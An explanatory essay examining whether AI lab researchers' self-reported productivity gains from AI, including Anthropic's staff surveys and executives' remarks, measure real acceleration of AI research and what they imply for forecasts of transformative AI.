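# AI Lab Researchers' Reports That AI Speeds Up Their Own Work, as Evidence About Timelines

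## What the reports claim and why they matter for forecasts

Researchers at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), say that AI now makes their own work much faster. Some say so in staff surveys, others point to the amount of code they produce, and executives make similar remarks in essays and interviews. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing almost all their coding to AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites his remark as a sign of how far the practice has spread.

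Many people outside the labs treat such reports as evidence about AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an essay about Anthropic's Mythos model called *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The essay considers a true fourfold gain very unlikely, but says that a real one would be reason to "radically shorten" the forecast. On that view, a large speedup inside a lab would matter a lot for forecasts, but it is hard to know whether the staff's figure describes one.

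### What researchers at a frontier lab do

AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of improving AI models, falls roughly into two jobs. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes them as follows. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, make programs run more efficiently and assemble datasets. In practice the jobs overlap, and the same person may do both.

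In a small project, a researcher might suspect that stricter filtering of a model's training data would make the model better at mathematics. Somebody has to write the filter, train one small model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, keep both runs going, and compare the scores. It is harder to judge whether the difference is real and whether it would still appear in a model hundreds of times larger. Most ideas fail at one of these steps, and the researcher drops them and starts again.

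Each of those training runs takes experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas rather than to train the main model. Experiment compute is scarce, so a lab with twice as many good ideas but the same number of chips cannot test twice as many of them at the same scale. A researcher who writes an experiment in ten minutes may still wait days for its result.

AI helps with some of these stages more than others, and the largest gains so far have been in engineering. Most of these come from coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now direct and review code instead of typing it. One machine learning researcher told the July 2025 Georgetown workshop that on well-chosen tasks AI models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken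 him hours. An employee of a frontier lab described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. Researchers also use language models to grade the output of other models, at a scale no human staff could match.

AI systems have taken on more of the research work since then. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026 describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. There is less evidence about how well AI can make those judgments, but Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would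 score better on benchmarks, in some cases outperforming human experts.

Frontier labs have two advantages over most other employers in using these tools. Their staff know the models' strengths and weaknesses and can choose suitable tasks, and the labs can adapt new models to their own research before the public can use them. A gain at Anthropic therefore may not appear at an ordinary software company, or vice versa.

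### The feedback loop

Unlike most industries, AI research makes a product that can speed up its own work. Better models help researchers work faster, and faster research in turn yields better models. The mathematician I. J. Good described an extreme version in 1964, predicting that the first machine smarter than humans would set off an "intelligence explosion". AI developing its own successors without human intervention is now called recursive self-improvement, and the labs are openly working toward it. OpenAI has announced a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

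This loop is the reason that a remark about somebody's working day can bear on a forecast at all. If AI already speeds up AI research, then progress may run faster than past trends suggest, and each further improvement may arrive sooner than the one before it. Some economic models, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, predict that automated research could compress many years of progress into months. (METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how much they speed up research.)

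However, the loop accelerates only if AI speeds up research by more than the difficulty of further improvements increases. Suppose that one round of improvement takes a lab twelve months and leaves its researchers working 1.5 times as fast. If the next round of equal size requires the same amount of research, it takes eight months. If it requires twice as much, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas, it takes sixteen months, and progress slows even though every researcher works faster than before.

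Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed about how that race would go, and Toner and colleagues sketch several possibilities. AI might take over a growing share of research, with the speedup rising from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then far beyond. Automation might instead bring weak returns and level off early. AI might also write all the code while people still had to devise research programs and run data centers. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, would then limit the gain, because speeding up some parts of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts take up more of the total time. Or researchers might keep discovering new kinds of work that AI could not yet do, so that progress was rapid and people remained central to it.

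The disagreement is hard to settle because early evidence fits more than one of these pictures. Someone who expects fast progress can treat any current weakness of AI as a gap that better tools will soon close, while a skeptic can accept every current gain and reply that the tasks AI has taken over were the easy ones to specify and check. Some observers see coding agents as the start of Good's intelligence explosion. Others compare them to spreadsheets or modern programming languages, which also made people much faster. A self-report of faster work, meaning a person's own estimate of how much AI changes their speed or output, is compatible with both views.

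### From a felt speedup to a date

Several different quantities link a researcher's sense of working faster to a change in the expected date of transformative AI. People often call all of them "speedup" or "uplift", which causes much of the confusion.

| Link in the chain | What it means |
|---|---|
| Felt speed | How much faster a person believes AI makes them. A self-report of speed gives this quantity. |
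| True speed on tasks (speed uplift) | How many times faster people finish a given set of tasks with AI than without it. For writing code alone, per hour spent on it, the term is coding uplift. |
| Researcher uplift | The factor by which a researcher's total useful output rises, as if the person worked that many times faster at everything. |
| Software progress multiplier | How many times faster algorithms and training methods improve with AI help than without it. |
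| Capability progress multiplier | How many times faster models improve overall, counting growth in computing power as well as better software. |
| Date | When a forecaster expects transformative AI, given the pace of progress and the distance left to cover. |

A figure for one link in the chain cannot be used as a figure for the next. How much faster people feel they work with AI differs from how much faster they actually work, because hardly anyone does the same task both with and without AI, so they have to guess how long the work would otherwise have taken. Toner and colleagues regard lab researchers as close observers but warn that their impressions are sometimes misleading.

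Even an accurate speed uplift figure covers only the tasks that were measured. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and a coding agent makes that half five times as fast, the old week's work now takes 60% of a week, so the researcher gets through it about 1.7 times as fast. The researcher may also start doing things that weren't worth the trouble before, such as making an extra chart or a tool for a minor annoyance. These count as fast work, but they add less value than the tasks the researcher would have done anyway. Value uplift is the factor by which a person produces more useful work once this change in tasks is counted. METR (2026) asked technical workers about speed and value separately because it expected changes in speed to typically overstate changes in value.

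Researcher uplift is the most demanding quantity in the chain, and the easiest to claim by accident. By Redwood Research's test, a lab has a researcher uplift of four if it would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a tenfold uplift as each researcher living in a "time warp bubble" and experiencing ten days for every day outside. That is worth more than nine extra colleagues, because a team of ten loses time to coordination and produces less than ten times one person's output. An employee who says "I'm four times as productive" may mean a researcher uplift of four, or only that the coding went quickly.

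When AI makes researchers faster, software progress speeds up by less, because researchers still have to test their ideas in experiments, and working faster does not give them more compute for those experiments. Models also improve because labs train them with more computing power every year. If AI leaves that growth unchanged, overall progress speeds up by less than software progress does.

So a speedup in researchers' work tends to produce a smaller speedup in AI progress. Cotra, who works at METR, reasons in the other direction that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. The size of the gap depends on how much of the researchers' work AI helps with, how tightly the compute available for experiments limits research, and how quickly good ideas run out. People who study these factors disagree about all three.

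To turn a present speedup into a date, a forecaster also has to judge how far today's models are from transformative AI and whether the faster pace will hold, fade or compound, which a measure of present speed doesn't show. If the pace of progress doubled and stayed doubled, a development ten years away at the old pace would be five years away. It would arrive sooner if the speedup compounded and later if it faded. The effect on a forecast also depends on what the forecaster had already assumed, because someone who expected the doubling has little reason to change their date when it happens.

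### Three findings that are hard to fit together

Anthropic's staff report severalfold gains from AI, and Cotra puts their informal estimates in the autumn of 2026 at about 12x. If that figure is read as researcher uplift, researchers would do a year's worth of work every month.

In a trial the year before, METR (2025) randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI allowed, so that any difference in results could be attributed to AI. The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The trial tested tools from early 2025, and METR's later data suggest that newer models do speed developers up. The result is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects programmers' speed today, but it is still a reason to be cautious about people's estimates of their own speed.

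But in November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported that many people had shortened their timelines because of this finding, and argued that those who shortened them a lot should have taken the insiders' warnings more seriously from the start.

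These findings concern different things, which removes some of the apparent conflict. The twelvefold gain is self-reported, the 19% concerns the time that particular programmers took on particular tasks, and the doubling describes a company's models. A twelvefold gain for researchers and a twofold gain in overall progress could both be true. Alternatively, the staff may overestimate their own gains several times over, and part of the doubling may have other causes. Outsiders can only partly check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

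## Working out what an insider's statement measures

When somebody at a frontier lab claims to work three times as fast with AI, it is natural to ask whether the person is exaggerating. Before anyone can answer that, it has to be clear what the figure describes. Four questions help to establish this:

- Whose work does it describe: one person's, a team's or the whole company's?
- Does it concern speed or value?
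- What is the baseline: no AI at all, or last year's AI?
- Is it an observation or a forecast?

The answers should come from the speaker's own words where possible, since a claim often grows as other people repeat it.

### Whose work

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, announced that he had written no code himself for more than two months. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) opened with the broader claim that Anthropic's engineers no longer write the code behind their products. Cherny's announcement covers one person, who runs Claude Code and presumably knows better than almost anyone how to get good results from it. When Anthropic counted for the whole company in May, it found that Claude had written more than 80%, but not all, of the code that staff merged into the codebase.

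A remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, changed as it spread. On April 30, 2026, while advising startup founders to adopt coding agents, he said that over the course of December these tools had gone from "writing 20% of your code to writing 80% of your code", according to the transcript, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026). He was talking about coding tools and their users in general. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026), citing Business Insider, gave the 80% as a share of OpenAI's own code. Brockman may well believe that too, since the same article quotes him as saying that it is hard to know what percentage AI is not writing. But The Next Web points out that the company-wide figure is itself ambiguous, since it could mean that AI writes 80% of the lines OpenAI keeps or that AI plays some part in 80% of the coding. In a podcast earlier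 in April, Brockman had used the same two percentages for the share of typical engineering tasks that models could do.

### Speed or value

The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure speed or value. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this point to Dario Amodei in February 2026, saying that compilers (programs that translate a programmer's code into machine instructions) already "write" all the final software, but nobody measures the productivity gain that way. In the interview, published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei agreed and called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion". He ranked it below four others, in ascending order: AI writing all the code, AI doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, AI doing all of those tasks, and a 90% fall in demand for software engineers.

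According to The Decoder, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says AI now finishes over a weekend experiments that used to take him a week of coding. A year before he said this, he was typing all his code by hand, without even autocomplete. His statement compares elapsed times, so his own effort may have fallen by much more. It also covers only the work he hands over, and he would not yet let AI "take the reins and design the whole thing".

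Value is harder to judge, because AI changes which tasks people do. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman said OpenAI used its own model to improve a chip's design in the last month before a deadline. The model found optimizations that were already on the engineers' list but that they would never have reached. These improved the chip, but they were worth less than the weeks of engineering they would have taken by hand, since the engineers had judged other work more important.

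Brockman also told Stratechery that software engineers are working harder than ever, because they can't recover the time an agent sits idle. If people work longer hours to keep their agents busy, some of the rise in each person's output comes from the extra hours rather than from faster work, and comparing this year's output with last year's doesn't separate the two.

### Compared with what

Speakers often omit the baseline, and sometimes they don't have a clean one. At an OpenAI forum event in July 2026, an employee recalled joining the company in January from a job where agents were uncommon. Almost overnight, he stopped writing and testing all his own code. His employer and his tools changed at the same time, so he can't easily tell how much of the difference came from AI.

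A speedup measured against last year's AI is smaller than one measured against working without AI. Suppose last year's tools made a researcher 1.2 times as fast as working without AI, and this year's make the same person 1.5 times as fast as last year's did. The total speedup is then 1.8x, so a researcher who reports "1.5x" and one who reports "1.8x" may be describing the same experience.

Even a speaker who names a baseline may remember it differently from one month to the next. In the February interview with Patel, Amodei estimated that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", compared with perhaps 5% six months before. He did not define "total factor", which economists use for gains in output after accounting for all inputs, including both labor and equipment. In a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he put the gain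 at 20–30%, up from 10–15% a year earlier. (Bloomberg published it in June, but a photo caption in Egypt Independent dates the conversation to April 30.) His estimates therefore imply a gain of 10–15% in spring 2025 but about 5% that August. The gain is unlikely to have shrunk over those months, so he was probably giving a rough impression each time.

### Observation or forecast

Many statements mix descriptions of current work with predictions. Brockman told Stratechery that software engineers "are all moving to being these higher-level managers, these directors", who supply vision and judgment while agents write the code. This is partly a description of how people at OpenAI already work and partly a prediction, since he expected coding to change even more over the following year.

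The most consequential insider statement of 2026 is almost purely a forecast. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that "based on internal results" he strongly expects the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He did not publish the results or give a figure for how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research today. Lab employees were more guarded in an open letter that July, which the Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark reprinted in his newsletter. They wrote that the leading companies believe they "could be close" to automating AI research, but that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict. Such forecasts have some value as expert opinion, but they do not measure current speed. A forecaster who treats them as measurements may count the same opinion twice.

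### Reading a coding figure as a research figure

The most common error is to apply a number about writing code to research as a whole. In an online discussion among AI forecasters in early 2025, one participant passed on research engineers' reports of speedups of more than 3x, and argued that a gain so large must be showing up in the pace of AI progress. Others doubted it. The participant then explained that the figure was for coding, and checked again with one of the engineers, who confirmed about 3x for writing code but added that the new bottleneck was waiting for experiments to run. A skeptic in the discussion guessed that, even if the 3x figure was true, algorithms might improve only about 30% faster.

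Researchers can make the same error about their own company. In late 2024 Eli Lifland, a forecaster and coauthor of the scenario *AI 2027*, and his colleagues surveyed a handful of frontier researchers. They asked for the "current productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance", which is a software progress multiplier for the whole company, compared with a world without any post-2022 AI. Lifland reported a median of 1.15x from four answers. A fuller list he posted has five answers, from just above 1.05x to 2x, with a median of 1.2x. The lowest came from someone who had already left frontier research.

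Lifland thought even these modest figures were too high. He expected respondents to underestimate how much computing power and data limit progress, especially on a written form with nobody to discuss the question with. Judging by their other answers, at least two had not understood the difference between faster work and faster progress. Lifland's own estimate was about 1.1x, and the *AI 2027* website put December 2024 at only 1.05x. A critic objected that cutting a 20% speedup to 5% after seeing the answers could hide a real signal, and asked for the correction to be fixed in advance. The direction of Lifland's correction is plausible, but a survey this small cannot establish its size. The answers are also too old to describe present conditions, since most date from November 2024, before Claude Code existed.

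Amodei's February interview is the clearest example because he gave both kinds of number in it. He said AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic but put the overall speedup at 15–20%. A listener who took the first figure to mean that AI did 90% of the research might have inferred a tenfold speedup.

A related mistake is to treat effort as output. In September 2026, OpenAI published a count of how much work its agents put in for each day of human labor. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) presented that count as days of "research output".

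Here is how the main statements answer the four questions.

| Statement | Whose work | Speed or value | Baseline | Observation or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, late 2024: median 1.15x | Whole company | Neither; pace of algorithmic progress | No AI from after 2022 | Estimate of the present |
| Research engineers, early 2025: about 3x | Individuals | Speed, on writing code only | Not stated; probably no AI | Observation, second-hand |
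| Cherny, January 2026: no code by hand | One person | Neither; share of code | His own earlier practice | Observation |
| Amodei, February 2026: 15–20% | Unclear; labs using coding models | Nearest to overall pace | Not stated; probably no AI | Estimate of the present |
| Brockman, April 2026: from 20% to 80% | Users of coding tools | Neither; share of code | The start of December 2025 | Observation, in round numbers |
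| Pachocki, 2026: a week's coding in a weekend | One person | Speed, on coding experiments | Coding by hand | Observation |
| Brockman, September 2026: engineers become directors | Software engineers in general | Neither; a change of role | The year before | Both |
| Pachocki, September 2026: speed could be sustained | AI development as a whole | Neither; pace of progress | The current pace | Forecast |

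Only two of these rows contain estimates of how much AI was speeding up AI development when the speaker made the statement, and both estimates are 1.2x or less. The striking numbers are all about code. None of the speakers gives a figure for researcher uplift, which is what listeners most often think they have heard.

### What insiders can see and what they stand to gain

Insiders can still be good witnesses. They have early access to models, including some the public can't use, such as Anthropic's Mythos, which Amodei held back from general release because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI employees also use the most powerful models "without thinking twice about cost or efficiency", according to Every. Kahn reports that by mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was spending more than $600 a day on running agents, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, or roughly $150,000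 and $1.75 million over 250 working days. Few programmers outside the labs have tried anything similar, so their experience is a weak reason to dismiss a lab researcher's report. But because spending varies so much among researchers, an enthusiastic report may come from one of the heaviest users and apply to few of that person's colleagues.

Insiders also know about the failures. The public hears about the models that ship and about successes like the one in Brockman's story of an OpenAI systems engineer, who gave a model a design document at night and woke to find a week of his team's work done. His colleagues would also know how many such attempts failed, which helps in judging whether more experiments produce more discoveries or only more failures.

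Insiders can't see how their own lab would have done without AI. Patel asked Amodei about the 2025 trial in which developers felt faster but were slower. Amodei replied that commercial pressure left Anthropic no room for that kind of self-deception, and that the gains showed up every few months in new models. The pressure is real, but a model launch doesn't show when the same model would have arrived without AI, and Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing too.

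Insiders have financial reasons to give high estimates. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents, so any report that their engineers work faster also advertises their products. The Next Web notes that OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026 and was aiming for a public listing at up to $1 trillion, and Fortune reported in October that Anthropic's seven cofounders were splitting a stake of $200 billion as their company prepared to go public. Less senior staff may have adoption targets to meet. People who want governments to act on AI risk also have a reason to stress how close automated research is, and Pachocki called for slowdowns and international coordination in his essay.

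Other interests lead insiders to report lower numbers. A lab that admits to a large acceleration invites regulation and shows its competitors what to copy. Expert programmers may be slow to credit a tool with work they take pride in. The question an insider is answering also matters. When Amodei gave his 15–20%, Patel had just asked why no lab with a superior coding model had pulled away from the others. The low figure was a convenient answer to that question, although it also looks like an admission against interest because Amodei sells coding agents.

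## Reading the surveys of Anthropic's staff

Statements by individuals depend on who speaks and what the interviewer asks. A survey puts the same question to many people, and Anthropic has run several among its staff since August 2025. The gain staff reported rose from 50% in the first survey to about fourfold in March 2026, and by that autumn they were informally estimating it at about twelvefold. But the respondents, the question and the baseline changed over that time, so part of the rise may come from changes in method.

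| When | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | How Claude affects their productivity | Average gain of 50% (1.5x) |
| November 2025 system card (Claude Opus 4.5) | 18 staff, mostly very heavy users | How much the model raises their productivity | Median 2x, mean 3.2x |
| February 2026 system card (Claude Opus 4.6) | 16 staff | The same, and whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher | Median 2x, mean 2.5x; five at first gave it 50% or more, or said something else |
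| March 2026 (Mythos Preview) | 130 staff on research teams | How much they produce compared with having no AI | Median about 4x |
| April 2026 system card (Mythos Preview) | 18 staff | Whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer | One said it already could; four gave it a 50% chance after three months of work on its tools |
| Autumn 2026 | Not published | Not published | About 12x |

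Anthropic meant several of these surveys as safety checks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. Anthropic used to check for this with automated tests, but its recent models pass nearly all of them, so it began asking staff what the models could do. It published the answers in system cards, which describe how it tested each new model.

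### The August 2025 survey

The earliest survey is also the best documented. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) collected 68 answers by posting the survey in internal chat channels and another 64 by directly messaging 207 people on 20 teams. Researchers then interviewed the first 53 people who responded. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and got a 50% productivity gain from it. They said these figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier.

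Anthropic calls this "a 2-3x increase", which is easy to misread. The gain from using AI grew by that factor, from 20% to 50%, but productivity itself rose by 25%, from 1.2 to 1.5 times its level without AI.

Anthropic also published its questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, which asks "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" and offers eight answers, from "I get less done than before" to ">100% more done in the same time". It doesn't define "before", so a respondent could compare the present with life before Claude, with the previous year, or with an imagined present without Claude.

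Fourteen percent of respondents chose the top answer, which has no upper limit and so covers both people who doubled their output and people who quintupled it. If all of them had quintupled it, the average gain would be about 40 percentage points higher than if they had all doubled it.

The questionnaire also encourages respondents to treat volume as productivity. Its question about Claude's effect on their "output volume" gives lines of code, documents and plots as examples, and describes less volume as "less productive".

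Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. Suppose someone's output rises from 100 units of work to 150. If 59% of the new total involves Claude, and 27% of that part is extra, about 24 units are work that would not have been done before. The other 126 units are only 26% more than the original 100. The value of the person's work would rise by between 26% and 50%, depending on how much the extra work is worth. This is a rough calculation that applies the group's averages to one person, but it shows how far a gain in output can exceed a gain in value.

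More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude. That was the lowest option, so it includes people who could delegate nothing. Anthropic adds that some respondents may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that the work needs no checking, and others that it needs only a light check.

The interviews help explain which work sped up. Staff handed Claude tasks that were easy to check, dull or unimportant, and generally kept strategy and design for themselves. Design and planning also showed the smallest gains in the survey. This is a serious limitation for forecasting, because research depends heavily on choosing the right experiment. Time savings varied widely. Some people spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up or understand its code.

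Anthropic acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. Enthusiasts and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to respond. The first question asked for the respondent's name, so staff may have given flattering answers about their employer's product. Few people can accurately remember how productive they were a year earlier, and those who had joined within the year would have had to describe a different job.

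Anthropic also discussed METR's 2025 trial, saying that the conditions behind the slowdown there, such as large codebases that the developers already knew well, closely match the work its staff choose not to give to Claude. That is a good reason to expect larger real gains at Anthropic than in the trial, but it does not show that the staff judge the size of those gains correctly.

### Small samples of heavy users

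For the November 2025 system card on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mainly from the 30 people who used Claude Code most. The participants spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, took notes and then estimated their productivity gain. The median estimate was 100%, or 2x, and the mean was 220%, or 3.2x.

The choice between the median and the mean mattered. Anthropic would rule out the dangerous capability if the median was below 3x and fewer than half of the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher. The median was comfortably below 3x, but the mean was above it.

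The published figures also show that the participants disagreed widely. Nine of the 18 reported a gain of at least 100% (2x), and the other nine reported less. For the overall mean to reach 220%, the first nine must have averaged at least 340% (4.4x). AI may have helped some participants far more than others, or they may have understood the question differently. The card doesn't define "productivity" or name a baseline, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right.

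Heavy users are a sensible group to ask for a safety check, because if even they think a model can't replace a junior colleague, it probably can't. But they are a poor guide to the average gain at the company. In August, 14% of respondents reported gains above 100%, while half of this group reported 100% or more. The newer model and the selection of heavy users may each explain part of that difference. Most of the 18 said they would rather lose the new model than Claude Code, the program through which they used it. Their estimates therefore describe the model and Claude Code together, and the new model alone may have added much less.

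The next survey, of 16 people, covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as quoted in the newsletter *The Memo* (2026), reported gains from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. If all 16 gave an estimate, the single answer of 700% raised the mean from about 115% to 152%. The median was the same as for the previous model and the mean was lower, but with so few respondents, this is almost no evidence of whether the gain grew or shrank between the two surveys.

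### METR's review of the 16-person survey

Anthropic put more weight on another question in the Opus 4.6 survey, about whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The survey was its main evidence that the models lacked this ability.

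In May, METR concluded that the evidence in the Risk Report did not adequately support this argument. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied instead on its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports of such automation after months of public use.

The survey's answer options were too coarse to support the conclusion that the risk was "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest probability a respondent could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Respondents who saw a 45% chance and those who saw a 1% chance would have chosen the same answer, so even if everyone had chosen it, the risk could still have been far higher.

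The wording may also have nudged staff toward reassuring answers. Anthropic told them that the survey was a main input into its decision on ASL-4, a level in its safety policy that calls for stronger protections. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated the wording and the small sample as minor problems.

Anthropic contacted the five people, out of 16, who did not initially choose the lowest answer. It said afterwards that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not check the other 11 in the same way. If some people misread the question in each direction, this procedure corrects only the mistakes that overstate the model's ability. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but found no sign that Anthropic had put strong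 pressure on anybody.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and explained to METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR considered the summary inaccurate and suggested saying that 15 people had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and to add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements, so it published a second version of the review without those two complaints. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but allowed it and removed nothing.

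METR's other two objections matter more for timelines. Its own trials had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work, and it doubted even more that they could judge what a model might do with better tools after spending little time with it. METR also argued that whether AI can replace a researcher is the wrong test for acceleration. If AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction, progress might be far faster even though no researcher had been fully replaced.

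Anthropic relied less on surveys for its next model. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that one of 18 staff thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would lower these numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6, but this time it published the answers without one. It now relied mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on daily use of the model and conversations with employees. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for such a judgment is hard to show to outsiders.

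### The fourfold gain from Mythos Preview

The same system card contains the most widely discussed survey result. Anthropic asked technical staff about "the productivity uplift they experience from Claude Mythos Preview relative to zero AI assistance". It reported that the "distribution is wide and the geometric mean is on the order of 4×." A geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n answers, so a few very large answers raise it less than they raise an ordinary mean. If two people report 2× and 8×, the geometric mean is 4× and the ordinary mean is 5×.

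This question has a clear baseline, which the earlier ones lacked. But the card does not define "productivity uplift", and gives neither the number of respondents nor the full question. Ryan Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research essay on Mythos, objected that the phrase could mean at least four things:

- researcher uplift, as if the staff worked faster at everything;
- how many times larger the staff would have to be, without AI, for the company to be equally well off;
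- how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI;
- what share of the work AI does.

The answers can differ greatly for the same person. A researcher who spends an hour having Claude produce charts that would have taken a week by hand gets a huge speedup figure for last week's work. But without AI, that researcher would probably have skipped most of the charts and done something more useful.

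Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the researcher uplift was about 1.55x. He also believed that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the matter would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x, but he offered no survey to support this. If he was right, the published average was more than twice the figure those employees would have given.

He also complained that Anthropic had disclosed almost nothing about how it ran the survey, including how long people spent on their answers. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June, described a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, which is probably the same survey. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output as they would have without any AI model, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". Anthropic referred readers to the system card for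 a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, for the method.

The phrase about projects addresses part of Greenblatt's objection by excluding projects that exist only thanks to AI. It does less to exclude extra tasks within a project, such as the charts. "Output" is still vague, because on a research team it might mean code, completed experiments or useful findings, which need not grow at the same rate. A team that runs four times as many experiments may learn less than four times as much if it runs the most promising ones first.

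Greenblatt had also asked how much Anthropic itself believed the 4x figure. In the system card, the company had said only that it took the figure seriously and that it fit the company's own experience. In June it wrote that it expected the true gain in March to have been "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the details of the question, and METR's research shows that developers can overestimate their gains. Anthropic still thought it plausible that a significant share of its technical staff did their core work several times faster than they could without AI. This is a real concession, but Anthropic gave no number, so a forecaster can't tell from it whether to use 3.5x or 2x.

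Another objection concerns Anthropic's claim that doubling overall AI progress would take an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times the 4x it observed. Greenblatt thought a researcher uplift of about 5x would be enough. Either Anthropic assumes that faster researchers contribute remarkably little to progress, or by 4x it means something weaker than researcher uplift. Greenblatt asked the company which it was, and the June essay does not address the question. The weaker meaning seems more likely, given how Anthropic later described the poll.

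Some direct evidence suggests that staff overestimated Mythos at first. In the early weeks of internal use, employees credited the model with several major independent research contributions. When Anthropic looked into each claim, it found a real contribution that was smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it mainly checked the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that staff undervalued.

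Greenblatt and METR suggested different ways to improve the surveys. METR recommended a larger sample. Greenblatt cared less about an unbiased sample than about hearing from employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means and are interested in forecasting AI. He also suggested that an outside organization run the surveys. A large poll better shows how a typical employee experiences the tools, but a few careful respondents may be better at estimating researcher uplift, an unfamiliar quantity. However, people who follow AI forecasting closely often have strong views about timelines, which may influence their estimates.

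### The informal twelvefold figure

The figure of about 12x has the least evidence behind it. Cotra mentions it in one sentence, as the gain Anthropic staff informally report from the company's internal models. She does not say how many people gave it, what they were asked or what baseline they used. She used it as a rough check on her own calculation, which suggested a labor uplift of about ten. She took no part in METR's assessment of Anthropic and has not seen the unredacted report. The 12x may be a common view among the staff or the impression of a few enthusiasts, so it doesn't belong on the same chart as the March median.

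By late 2026 it had also become harder for employees to estimate how long their work would take without AI. In Anthropic's June essay, one employee mentioned not having written any code for about five months. Someone in that position has to imagine working without AI, and may have become worse at it. One engineer in the 2025 interviews already spoke of "atrophying in my skills". Suppose a task used to take four hours by hand and now takes one hour with AI, a gain of 4x. If the same person, out of practice, would now need six hours by hand, they would correctly report a gain of 6x even though the AI helps no more than before. Some newer employees may never have done the job without AI, and so have no experience to compare with.

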